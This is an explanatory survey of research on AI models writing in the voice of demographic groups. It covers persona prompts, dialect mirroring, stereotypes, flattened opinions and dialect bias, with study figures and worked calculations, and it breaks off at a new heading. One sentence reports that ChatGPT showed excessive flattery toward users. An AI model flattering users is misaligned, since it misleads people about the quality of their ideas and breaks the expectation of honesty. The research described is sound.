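# Risks of AI systems that speak in the voice of a demographic group

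## What it means for a model to speak as a member of a group

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models and by default answer in a neutral, standard register. Companies, researchers and users can also have them write in a group voice, which is a way of writing or speaking that readers associate with an age, regional, ethnic or cultural group. The worry is that asking for the style may also produce unwanted content, such as abusive language, a false picture of what the group's members believe, or stereotypes. A stereotype is a trait, flattering or not, that someone attributes to people because of their group.

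### Where a model's voice comes from

In pre-training, one stage of building a model, developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Each time the model predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it. After the words "I told my nan I'd pop round for", a well-trained model will give "tea" a high probability and "brunch" a lower one.

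Pre-training produces a base model, which continues any document in the same manner. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that to continue a web forum thread well, the model has to simulate the people posting in it, including their goals and writing styles. A base model can therefore write in a great many voices but has no fixed voice of its own.

Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that has a settled manner and refuses certain requests. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, then adjust its weights to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues describe the assistant as one of many characters the model can simulate, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

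### Three ways to give a model a group voice

The easiest way to make a model speak as a member of a group is a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. The instruction becomes part of the text the model continues, so it changes the model's predictions but not its weights. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, took the prompts from 47 research papers and found that they varied in two ways. A prompt may address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe someone in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or open an interview in which the interviewee has already stated a gender and ethnicity. It may also state the group in plain words, list it as a form would ("a person of gender 'female'"), or imply it only through a name such as "Ms. Hernandez". Combining these gives nine types of prompt, and they found that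 the choice among them affects how stereotyped the output is.

Users don't need technical skill to make a model speak as a member of a group. In January 2025, OpenAI added a settings screen where ChatGPT users could give the chatbot traits such as "chatty" or "Gen Z" (ProPakistani, *You Can Now Give ChatGPT Personality Traits Like "Chatty" or "GenZ"*, 2025).

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compares persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a system of eleven adapters (small add-on sets of weights), each for one gender, age group, region or political leaning. Its makers trained the German adapter on r/AskAGerman, a Reddit forum where people put questions to Germans. A persona prompt draws on what the model has already learned about Germans from any source,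 while the adapter learns from text supposedly written by Germans themselves. The people who answer questions on that forum are hardly representative of Germany.

In mirroring, the model takes up the style of whoever is writing to it, whether or not anyone mentions a group. Companies sometimes explicitly instruct a model to do this. Willison (2025) reproduced a line from ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions that OpenAI places before a conversation: "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." OpenAI replaced that prompt in April 2025 while it dealt with excessive flattery in the model, and later confirmed that this line had not caused the flattery.

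In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) measured how much ChatGPT and its users mirror each other's wording, using logs of real conversations in eight languages, all with the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The measure is how often a reply contains a kind of word when the previous message contained it, minus how often replies contain it overall. For frequent nouns in English, the difference was 0.442 for ChatGPT and 0.141 for its users. For function words such as pronouns and articles, it was 0.068 for ChatGPT and 0.035 for users. Part of the noun result may come from staying on topic, although Blevins tried to limit this by picking nouns that have synonyms.

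In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) had native speakers put 287 requests into six varieties of English, including African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety that many African Americans use. The researchers then counted dialect features in the replies, ignoring any wording copied from the request. A score of 0 means that replies to dialect and standard requests do not differ, and 1 means that they differ as much as the requests themselves do. Five deployed chatbots scored at most 0.009 for AAE, but between 0.116 and 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. The low AAE scores do not reflect inability, since the open model OLMo-2-7B produced AAE features at more than half the rate of authentic text when the researchers explicitly asked for the user's variety. So if a chatbot writes noticeable AAE, somebody has probably instructed or trained it to do so.

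Training a model to mirror users' dialect can also make it use too much dialect. Kou and colleagues gave a small model 60,000 extra pairs of replies in which the dialect version always counted as better. Across four training runs, the model used the trained dialect features at about one to more than nine times the rate of the Singlish (Colloquial Singapore English) speakers it was answering. It also used dialect when answering people who had written in Standard English. A second training design, which penalised both too much and too little dialect, increased matching without detectably increasing dialect in answers to Standard English writers.

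### Who does this, and why

Characters are the most visible use. The language-learning app Duolingo lets learners hold video calls with Lily, whom Duolingo describes as "a sarcastic emo teenage girl". The company writes a prompt that has to keep each call at the learner's level, give it a purpose and make the model sound like Lily. Duolingo does this for commercial reasons, and told Fortune (2024) that Lily's humour makes practice memorable and keeps people engaged. Other examples include companion bots, which are chatbots with a fixed character that companies offer for friendship, romance or entertainment, and the older chatbots Tay and Lee Luda. The makers of Tay and Lee Luda built them to sound young, although neither originally got its manner from a written prompt of this kind.

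Localised products are another use. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. Most countries cannot build a leading model, and OpenAI reports that their governments want more than a translated American product. OpenAI counts local accents and cultural norms as part of local relevance, so a school tool comes close to speaking in a group's voice even when nobody has asked it to play a character.

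Models also speak as members of a group when they simulate survey respondents. A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a model produces from respondents' demographic profiles, and it appeals because it costs less than asking people. The consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs tested AI shoppers against 57 US surveys of personal-care products with 9,300 human respondents. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the method reached about 90 per cent of the reliability of a human survey, but the test compared it with people's answers to hypothetical questions, not with what they bought. Political campaigns are also interested. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes simulated focus groups whose members differ in age, ethnicity, region and religion.

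Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, identify four types of reasons researchers put an identity into a prompt. Only a member of the group can answer some questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. For other questions, such as those about immigration, identity is relevant but not required. Others call for subjective judgement, such as whether a message is offensive. Sometimes researchers just want a wider range of answers, for example when testing a product.

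### Style and content

Style is grammar, spelling, vocabulary and tone. Content is the claims, attitudes and topics in the text, as well as conduct such as flirting with the user or urging something reckless. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to save money. A neutral answer might be: "Set up an automatic transfer of 10% of your pay to a savings account, so the money moves before you can spend it." A version in youthful slang changes the style: "ok so lowkey just set up an auto transfer, 10% of ur pay straight to savings, so it dips before u can spend it fr." A third version changes the content too: "ok so i'm broke again lol, blew my whole pay on sneakers and forgot rent was a thing. but fr set up an auto transfer, 10% of ur pay straight to savings."

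All three replies give the same sound advice, but only the third adds a stereotype, because the request for a young voice included nothing about being poor or careless with money. Many twenty-year-olds are broke, so one such reply proves little. The evidence of a stereotype is the same trait recurring across many replies that have nothing in common except the group.

Companies distinguish between a model's style and its substance when they explain their products. On its help page about ChatGPT's personalities, OpenAI says that a personality affects only how the chatbot communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. OpenAI's localisation policy allows changes to language or tone but not to the substance or balance of facts.

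Style is hard to separate from content in practice. The same help page shows sample replies to a user who has waited an hour for an answer to a message and wonders whether they are overthinking it. The "Professional" personality replies, "yes, you're probably overthinking it". The "Efficient" reply is that nothing can be concluded from an hour's silence without more data. These are illustrations, not measurements, but they differ in judgment as well as style. A choice of style can also be a stereotype in itself. When a model answers an English prompt partly in Spanish because its persona is Hispanic, Lutz and colleagues count this as treating Hispanic Americans as perpetual foreigners.

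Kou and colleagues held content constant by writing pairs of replies that differ only in dialect features, such as "your sister, who keep dragging you" and "your sister, who keeps dragging you". Any difference in how training affects the two replies therefore comes from the dialect, not the message. Most studies of persona prompts lack this control because the model writes a new answer each time and may change both the dialect and the message.

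### Four questions with separate answers

Whether a group voice is harmful is several questions, and a reply can do well on one but badly on another.

- Does the text carry stereotypes? The third savings answer does, without a rude word in it.
- Is it more toxic or dangerous? Researchers often use a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or abusive. Danger is a wider matter than rudeness: friendly advice to stop taking a prescribed medicine would get a low score. A reply full of swearing, for its part, may attribute nothing to any group.
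- Does it misstate what the group thinks? Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the views on immigration of a person with impaired vision, and the reply dwelt on being unable to see the crowds at the border. That is perfectly polite. It is also a sighted person's idea of what blindness does to a political opinion. They call the fault misportrayal: output that resembles what outsiders say about a group more than what its members say.
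- Do members of the group object? Accuracy does not settle this, since people may dislike a faithful imitation when it comes from a company's product. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that wrote AAE did no better than standard-English ones even among AAE speakers, yet users preferred an African American voice in spoken conversation. Users of queer slang, in *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), had no strong preference between a chatbot that used it and one that did not. Kou and colleagues hold that whether a model should reply in a variety is for its speakers to decide.

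Avoiding stereotypes and representing a group's opinions can require opposite behavior from a model. Lutz and colleagues argue that when a model writes self-descriptions for imagined people, the texts should not differ merely because of race or gender, since real self-descriptions seldom divide along those lines. When it answers opinion surveys, however, its answers should differ wherever the real groups' answers do. A model that ignored group labels would meet the first standard but not the second. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated respondents tend to make the opposite error, exaggerating the differences between groups.

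Each kind of evidence covers only some of these risks. Theories of how models learn give reasons to expect stereotypes and misstated opinions, but not estimates of how often they occur. Prompting experiments, which compare a model's output with and without a persona, can measure stereotypes and toxicity, but they cannot show that a model has a group's opinions wrong unless the researchers also ask the group. Comparing the model's answers with real survey answers provides direct evidence of such errors, but little evidence about tone or offence. Judgements by people who speak an imitated dialect are the best evidence on whether members object, and they can expose stereotypes that a classifier misses. Fine-tuning experiments test whether training on a narrow set of texts leads to harmful content, usually under laboratory conditions. Records of deployed chatbots show what the public encountered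 and complained about, but they rarely include an otherwise identical bot with a neutral voice, so they seldom show whether the voice caused the problems.

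## Why stereotypes might come with the style

There are three arguments that an AI system speaking in a demographic group's voice will tend to produce stereotypes, even when nobody asks for them. The proposed causes are who wrote the training text, how training scores a model, and what a manner of speaking suggests about the speaker. Each would call for a different remedy.

### Text about a group and text by its members

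Wang and colleagues first point out that the web text used to train models rarely records who wrote it. A twenty-year-old complaining about rent online does not usually mention being Gen Z. The phrase "a Gen Z person" appears mostly in discussions of that generation, and the writer may well be fifty. A persona prompt containing the phrase therefore leads the model towards text about the group, which Wang and colleagues think is at least as likely to come from outsiders as from members.

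Some invented numbers show how this would work. Suppose that 80% of the passages a model draws on after reading the label are outsiders' descriptions, and that 30% of those contain a stereotype. The other 20% are members' own writing, of which 5% contains one. If the output has the same mix as the passages, the share of it containing a stereotype is:

0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25, or 25%

Now suppose the prompt replaces the label with a name that is common in the group. Names often appear as bylines and signatures, next to text that the named person wrote, so the outsiders' share might fall to 40%:

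0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15, or 15%

Stereotypes become less common without anyone telling the model to avoid them. Wang and colleagues suggest using names for this reason, and found that names partly helped.

Real models do not look up passages in fixed proportions, so the example shows only the direction of the effect. The argument suggests that the groups that fare worst should be those that outsiders mention more often than members do. Wang and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. White people rarely mention their own race because they see it as the norm, while other people often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

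Many websites have a page where the owner says who they are, and *AboutMe* (2024) used these pages to sort sites by the owner's social role. It also found that the filters developers use to select "high-quality" training text favour content from people in some roles over others. So even where members of a group identify themselves, a model may be trained on an unrepresentative selection of their writing.

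Outsiders also write in a group's style, which is a more serious complication. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 open collections of training text for African American English (AAE) and found it in at most about 0.18% of the documents in any collection. Three annotators who speak AAE read samples from C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and judged 51% of the texts with AAE features unlikely to be by a native speaker. Of those, 70% did not seem to be written by a human, and the rest included forum posts and company accounts with lines such as "Ball out by clicking the link below." About 12% of the documents that a classifier labeled as AAE overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to everyday speech regardless of who wrote them.

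The annotators also rated 24.5% of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they agreed on this no more than chance would predict, so the figure is weak evidence. The finding about native speakers is more reliable because agreement there was substantial. It means that even without the label, a prompt containing AAE features can lead a model to draw on outsiders' imitations of AAE.

### Whether training flattens groups

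Wang and colleagues' second argument is about flattening, in which a model's output varies less within a group than real members do. They argue that cross-entropy loss, the penalty that training usually reduces, rewards a model for producing the most likely text and so discourages varied answers.

This is not quite how cross-entropy works. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 60% of a group's members answer "yes" to some question and 40% answer "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of q. Its average penalty is:

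−0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

Suppose 60% of a group answers "yes" to a question and 40% answers "no", and a model gives "yes" a probability of q. The model's average penalty (log loss) is 0.67 at q = 0.6, 0.98 at q = 0.9 and 1.85 at q = 0.99. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real split, and a model that exaggerates the majority receives a large penalty each time the answer is "no". A model that learned the split perfectly would answer "no" 40% of the time if people sampled from it without any adjustment.

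Models learn imperfectly, and they may learn small subgroups badly because they have seen little text from them. But the training loss alone gives no reason to expect a model to portray a group that splits 60/40 as unanimous. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument that predictions vary less than real answers whenever a description of a person does not determine what that person will say. This holds for a system that returns its single best guess for each person, but not for one that samples its answers from the right probabilities.

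Sampling settings may also contribute to stereotyping. One of them, temperature, controls how strongly a model favours likely words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the software squares each probability, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. As T approaches zero, the probability of the majority answer approaches one.

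Lowering the temperature does not always produce more stereotypes. In the invented example above, 25% of the output contained a stereotype. If a single word choice determined whether it appeared, a temperature of 0.5 would cut that share to 10%. A lower temperature makes common traits more common at the expense of rare ones, so it spreads a stereotype only when the stereotype is already the most likely thing for the model to write.

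Temperature explains little of the observed flattening. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and still got flat answers, and they attributed the particular flatness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to post-training. Ziaei tested the effect of post-training more directly with Tulu 3, which includes a model from each stage of post-training, starting from the base model Llama 3.1 70B. The models answered World Values Survey questions as respondents from 12 countries, and Ziaei divided the spread of their answers by the spread of the real ones, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. The base model scored 1.22. The score fell to 0.59 after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from examples of good replies, and was still about 0.6 after later stages.

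All of these runs used a temperature of zero, so temperature cannot explain the difference between them. Ziaei also raised the temperature to 1 on two models further trained on survey answers. One went from 0.50 to 0.51 and the other from 0.62 to 0.65.

Some of the variety in the base model's answers is probably noise, since it matched individual respondents' answers 50.3% of the time, and always giving the most common answer to each question would have matched 52.6%. But its answers as a whole were closer to the real distributions than those of any other model in the test. *SimBench* (2025) found a similar pattern. Base models simulated people more accurately than instruction-tuned models on questions that divide people, and less accurately on questions where people agree.

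Wang and colleagues were right that models flatten groups, but cross-entropy loss is probably not the reason, since the first stage of Tulu's post-training uses the same loss as pre-training. The most likely explanation is the change in training text. Pre-training text contains many people's answers to the same question, while post-training examples mostly show one helpful assistant's answer. A model that faithfully matches the post-training examples will give less varied answers.

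### A way of speaking suggests a speaker

If a model continues text by simulating whoever might have written it, as Marks and colleagues propose, then slang or dialect is evidence about the writer. The model may infer a type of person from the style and fill in the rest of that person's character, including traits nobody asked for.

Linguists have long described something similar in human listeners. They call it indexicality, meaning that a feature of speech indexes, or points to, a social type. In "Indexical order and the dialectics of sociolinguistic life" (2003), Michael Silverstein described how such meanings build up. People in one region may pronounce a word differently, and once others notice, the pronunciation can start to sound rustic or friendly. Penelope Eckert added in "Variation and the indexical field" (2008) that one feature has a range of possible meanings. Saying "workin'"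 for "working" can sound relaxed, unpretentious or uneducated, depending on who says it and to whom.

Jane Hill, who wrote about mock Spanish from the 1990s onwards, described a style that carries a stereotype with it. English-speaking Americans say "no problemo" or "el cheapo" as a joke and come across as easygoing. But Hill argued that "el cheapo" is funny only to people who already connect Spanish with cheapness. The joke passes on a low opinion of Spanish speakers without anyone stating it. Imitations of African American English (AAE) can work in the same way. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gives such parodies, known as "mock ebonics", as a drastic example of the prejudice in web text. A model that learns AAE partly from these parodies learns their insulting stereotypes along with the grammar.

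### What models associate with dialects

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether models connect AAE with particular traits. They adapted the matched-guise test, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They took 2,019 tweets in AAE with standard English translations, and put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says ... tends to be". One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". They then compared the probabilities the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. They also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects and got broadly the same results.

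The models are now old, but the results shaped later work. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly associated with African American English (AAE) included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which Americans had also chosen for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers named the race instead of using the dialect, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. In an invented murder trial where the defendant's only statement was a tweet, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the tweet was in AAE and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

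Two further results fit the idea of an inferred speaker. Texts with more AAE features produced stronger stereotypes. Tests with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with deliberately garbled text showed that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors explained the results.

Similar associations appear in newer models and another language. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on Wikipedia passages in seven German dialects, each paired with a standard German version. The models had to assign adjectives to the two writers and, in a separate task, make decisions about them, such as which job or home to recommend. A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means no pattern. On the trait "uneducated", GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for adjectives and 0.91 for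 decisions. Garbled standard German produced weaker effects than real dialect for every trait except friendliness.

The format probably inflates these scores, because the models had to choose between two writers. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models rate AAE and standard English tweets on twelve traits, sometimes one at a time and sometimes in pairs. The models rated AAE worse either way, but for one, DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger when it saw both tweets together. A chatbot writing in a group voice is not usually comparing two people, so the ratings of single tweets are the better guide. Those effects were mostly small to moderate, and largest for traits closely related to language, such as being articulate.

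Bui and colleagues also found that naming a dialect usually produced more bias than showing it, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that naming a race produced less bias than showing a dialect. The two results are compatible if developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about dialect. Bui and colleagues suggest this, noting that safety work has concentrated on problems like racism and sexism.

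If models infer a specific kind of speaker, different dialects should bring different stereotypes. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested this by asking ten open models what a tenant, neighbour or roommate who said a given sentence would be like. For a prospective neighbour, AAE raised the probability of "shady" the most, while Nigerian Pidgin more than doubled the probability of "foreign". Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, attracted fewer negative words than standard American English.

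These results are weaker than they seem. The average effects were small, and only modestly larger than those from changing a trivial detail, such as whether the person liked red or blue. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them. Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely as descriptions of a roommate, a pattern that doesn't match any stereotype.

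### Whether post-training breaks the link

Post-training is meant to make models less harmful, but it may not remove these associations. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was also trained on human ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, adjectives tied to African Americans by name rose in favourability from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. Adjectives tied to AAE went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance.

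Two commercial models may differ in more than their post-training, so Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did the post-training themselves. They applied three methods of learning from human preferences to Llama 3 8B, and one of them to Mistral, a model of similar size. The models' associations with dialect barely changed, while those with named races changed more. The overall pattern also persisted when they translated about 75,000 training examples into AAE. In Llama 3, however, AAE was associated with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones.

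Barnhart and colleagues trained only small add-on sets of weights, on data about harmlessness in general. Kondapally and colleagues targeted the problem directly by training a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. The gap between the ratings shrank for some traits and grew for others. Ordinary post-training seems to leave the link between dialect and traits mostly in place, but these experiments are too small to rule out breaking it with better data.

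These studies are also limited because they all measure what a model attributes to someone else who writes in a dialect. The concern about group voices is what the model writes when it uses the dialect itself. The same probabilities may well affect both, since in each case the model predicts what goes with a style. But a model could rate AAE speakers as less articulate and still write a sensible answer in AAE.

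### The case that style and content can come apart

Nothing in the grammar of African American English implies an opinion or a temperament, and its speakers write about all kinds of subjects. Kou and colleagues' matched reply pairs show that training data can vary the dialect without changing the message.

There is some evidence that dialect and stereotypes can be separated inside a model too. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal calculations while it runs, without any training. The paper identified a direction in those calculations that corresponds to dialect. Pushing six open models along it made them much more likely to continue AAE text in AAE, and largely preserved their fluency in standard English. If that direction is specific to dialect, developers might be able to increase dialect without increasing anything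 else. But the experiment measured only dialect and fluency, so we don't know whether stereotypes increased as well.

The accounts make different predictions, which experiments on models' own writing can check:

| Account | Where stereotypes or flattening should appear | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authors | In answers to prompts that name a group, especially one that outsiders discuss more than members do | Names instead of labels; further training on members' own writing |
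| Post-training and low temperature | In any persona: answers too alike, with common stereotypes more common and rare ones rarer | Base models; a higher temperature, if the model's own probabilities still contain the variety |
| Inferred speaker | Even when the prompt asks only for a style, with more stereotypes in heavier dialect and different ones for each dialect | Training text that pairs the style with many kinds of content |
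| Separable style | Only where something other than the style brings them in, such as the topic or the character description | Writing the answer first and changing the dialect afterwards |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Suppose a model adds stereotypes when a user asks for an answer in slang, but not when the user asks it to rewrite a finished answer in slang. Then the model can change the style without adding stereotypes, but only does so when the content is already written.

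## Prompting experiments on stereotypes

If models learn about a group mainly from outsiders, naming the group in a prompt should bring out stereotypes, and hinting at it should bring out fewer. Researchers have tested this by having models write as members of a group and searching the text for stereotypes. Many use a method that Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) introduced in *Marked Personas*.

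### How marked words work

Older tests of bias could detect only stereotypes from a list of known ones, and Cheng and colleagues wanted a method that needed no list. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered 15 groups, made up of men, women and nonbinary people who were Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern or White. Each model wrote 90 self-descriptions per group, for a total of 2,700 across both models.

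The researchers then looked for marked words, which are words a model uses significantly more for one group than for a reference group treated as the default. The idea comes from linguistics, where the unmarked case usually goes unstated, as whiteness does in American writing. They used white people as the default for race and men as the default for gender.

To find the marked words for a group, they counted every word in that group's texts and in the default group's texts, and gave each word a score. The score is a weighted log-odds ratio, which the political scientists Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn published in 2008:

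z = [ln((a + p) / (A + P − a − p)) − ln((b + p) / (B + P − b − p))] / √(1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p))

Here a is the number of times the word appears in the group's texts, and A is the total number of words in those texts. The default group's counts are b and B. The counts p and P come from the other texts in the experiment, which serve as a background collection. The top line is the difference in the word's log odds between the two groups. The bottom line estimates how much that difference would vary by chance. A word counts as marked if its score is above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 95% level.

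Suppose "petite" appears 30 times in 10,000 words written as Asian women, 4 times in 10,000 words written as white people, and 20 times in a background of 100,000 words. The numerator is ln(50/109,950) − ln(24/109,976), or about 0.73. The denominator is √(1/50 + 1/24), or about 0.25. The score is 2.96, so the word is marked. If "calligraphy" appears 3 times in the Asian women's texts, never in the white people's and once in the background, its score is only 1.24. It is not marked, because the background count keeps a few uses from being treated as a pattern.

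A word counts as marked for a group defined by both race and gender only if it passes a comparison for each. For Asian women, "petite" must pass the comparison by race and also distinguish texts written as Asian women from texts written as men.

A high score is strong evidence that a difference exists, but the difference may be small and may be unrelated to a stereotype. More text produces more marked words, because smaller differences then reach the threshold. Comparing the number of marked words between two prompts is therefore fair only if both produced similar amounts of text.

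### Stereotypes in self-descriptions

The marked words for white personas mostly described eye, hair and skin colour, such as "blue" and "blonde". The words for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "silky", and those for Latina women included "vibrant" and "curvaceous". "Headscarf" and "religious" were among the words for Middle Eastern personas, and "strength" and "resilience" were among those for Black women. The words for nonbinary personas were nearly all about gender.

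None of the top words was negative. The self-descriptions had an average sentiment of 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. Cheng and colleagues argue that flattering stereotypes can still do harm. Praising Black women for resilience treats their hardship as normal, and earlier research linked the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress.

Some marked words contradicted old stereotypes. In GPT-3.5's texts, "independent" was a top word only for women and "powerful" only for Black people. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias caused this, but they could not check because OpenAI had not published enough about its methods. Singling out women as independent still implies that independence is remarkable in a woman.

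The same patterns appeared when the models wrote stories instead of self-descriptions. Martial arts, for example, were typical of the stories about Asian characters.

Lutz and colleagues repeated the experiment with five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, using the nine prompt types described earlier. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups, 100 times for each prompt. Before counting words, the researchers deleted any group labels, names and pronouns that a model had copied from its prompt.

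The themes were much the same as in GPT-4: resilience for Black personas, heritage for all nonwhite personas, faith for Middle Eastern personas and gender for nonbinary personas. White personas were stereotyped too, with "yoga" among the most frequent marked words for white women and "beer" among those for white men.

Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had the worst results overall, with more marked words and less varied texts. When the researchers accounted for prompt type, Hispanic personas had significantly more marked words than white ones in four of the five models, and Middle Eastern personas did in three. Nonbinary personas had significantly more marked words than male ones in only one model, but their texts were significantly less varied in four.

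Hispanic personas also caused models to switch language. All the prompts were in English, yet up to 10.5% of the answers for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other group. The rate varied greatly between prompts. For example, 98.8% of OLMo-2-32B's self-descriptions were in another language when the prompt had the form "Think of a Hispanic woman", but none were when the prompt gave only a Hispanic surname.

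### Names and interviews as remedies

Changing the prompt reduced stereotypes in every model that Lutz and colleagues tested. In Llama-3.3-70B, using a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of stating the group removed about 14 marked words per group and prompt. Presenting the persona as an interview, instead of writing "You are a Hispanic woman", removed about 12. In OLMo-2-7B, which started with fewer, the reductions were about 4.5 and 3.5. Both changes also made a model less likely to mention resilience when speaking as a Black persona, or heritage when speaking as a non-white one.

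The result for names fits the theory that group labels lead models to draw on text written by outsiders. Another possible explanation is that the model sometimes fails to recognise the group from the name. The surnames for Black personas included Jeanbaptiste, and one model turned Mr. Jeanbaptiste into a history enthusiast from Paris. A description of a Frenchman will contain few stereotypes about Black Americans. This mistake matters little to a company that just wants a believable character, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to simulate Black Americans.

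In interviews, Gemma-3-27B often dropped the persona and answered as an AI or refused, and for some combinations it did so every time. The researchers excluded these answers, which left less text and so fewer chances for a word to reach the threshold for counting as marked. This cannot explain the whole improvement, since three other models also had fewer marked words in interviews but hardly ever dropped the persona.

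Neither remedy has been tested under the conditions of a typical product. Lutz and colleagues put every persona in the user's message, while a company would usually put its character in the system prompt. The placement may matter. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models show more bias when a description of the user is in the system prompt.

Choosing a larger model did not help. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B had the most marked words and the least variety, and the smallest model, OLMo-2-7B, did best. Size may not be the cause, though, because OLMo-2-32B did better than Gemma-3-27B despite being larger.

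### Stereotypes in how a text generalises

Abstract wording can also convey a stereotype. Psychologists have found that people speak more abstractly when someone's behaviour fits a stereotype. They might say "he came ten minutes late" of most people, but describe someone they expected to be late as "unreliable", which turns one event into a trait.

Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) looked for this habit in six open models in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*. They collected 710 pairs of a group and a trait, such as Germans and punctuality, from a Reddit thread in which people named stereotypes that were true of themselves. The models then wrote short texts about, for example, a German who is always on time, one who is not, and one with an unrelated trait such as hating mice. The models wrote both as a plain assistant and as 11 political or generational personas, such as a socialist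 or a member of Gen Z.

The personas made almost no difference to how abstract the models' language was. One measure was concreteness, on a scale from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). For the stereotypical traits, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 2.99 as an assistant, 2.98 as the generational personas and 2.95 as the political ones. Models also did not write differently about Gen Z when their persona belonged to Gen Z, although people tend to generalise less about their own group.

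Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts were about equally stereotyped, whichever persona the model was given. This conclusion is doubtful, because the abstraction scores also barely differed between the punctual German and the German who hates mice. If abstraction were a good sign of stereotyping in model-written text, the description of the punctual German should have been more abstract. Either the models generalise about everyone or the measure does not work on their writing. We cannot tell which from the human texts, since they all came from the Reddit thread and expressed stereotypes.

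The personas did change the wording. When the researchers read 720 answers from the two largest models, they also found familiar themes, such as members of marginalised groups overcoming hardship. So the texts may still have contained stereotypes, even though the researchers found no effect on abstraction.

### Guessing the group from the personality

In a persona prompt, the user names a group and the model fills in a character. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *The Personality Trap*, giving five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asking them to describe a person who matched each one, including the person's age, gender, race, religion and sexual orientation.

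The imagined people were mostly white, averaged about 30 years old, and lived in large American cities. None was Muslim or Jewish. The researchers then changed the answers to give every person the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of nonbinary people rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other three models showed no similar rise, and in one of them, Llama-3.1-70B, the share of men rose from 78% to 94%.

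Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to being nonbinary or LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models treat these identities as a sign of disorder. But some of the questionnaire's psychoticism items are about convention more than aggression, such as whether marriage is old-fashioned and should be done away with. So a model may have associated nonbinary people with unconventional views, which is still a stereotype but a less hostile one.

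The result also doesn't show how these models would write as a nonbinary person. A model could make nearly every antisocial character nonbinary even if few of its nonbinary characters are antisocial.

### When a difference is a stereotype

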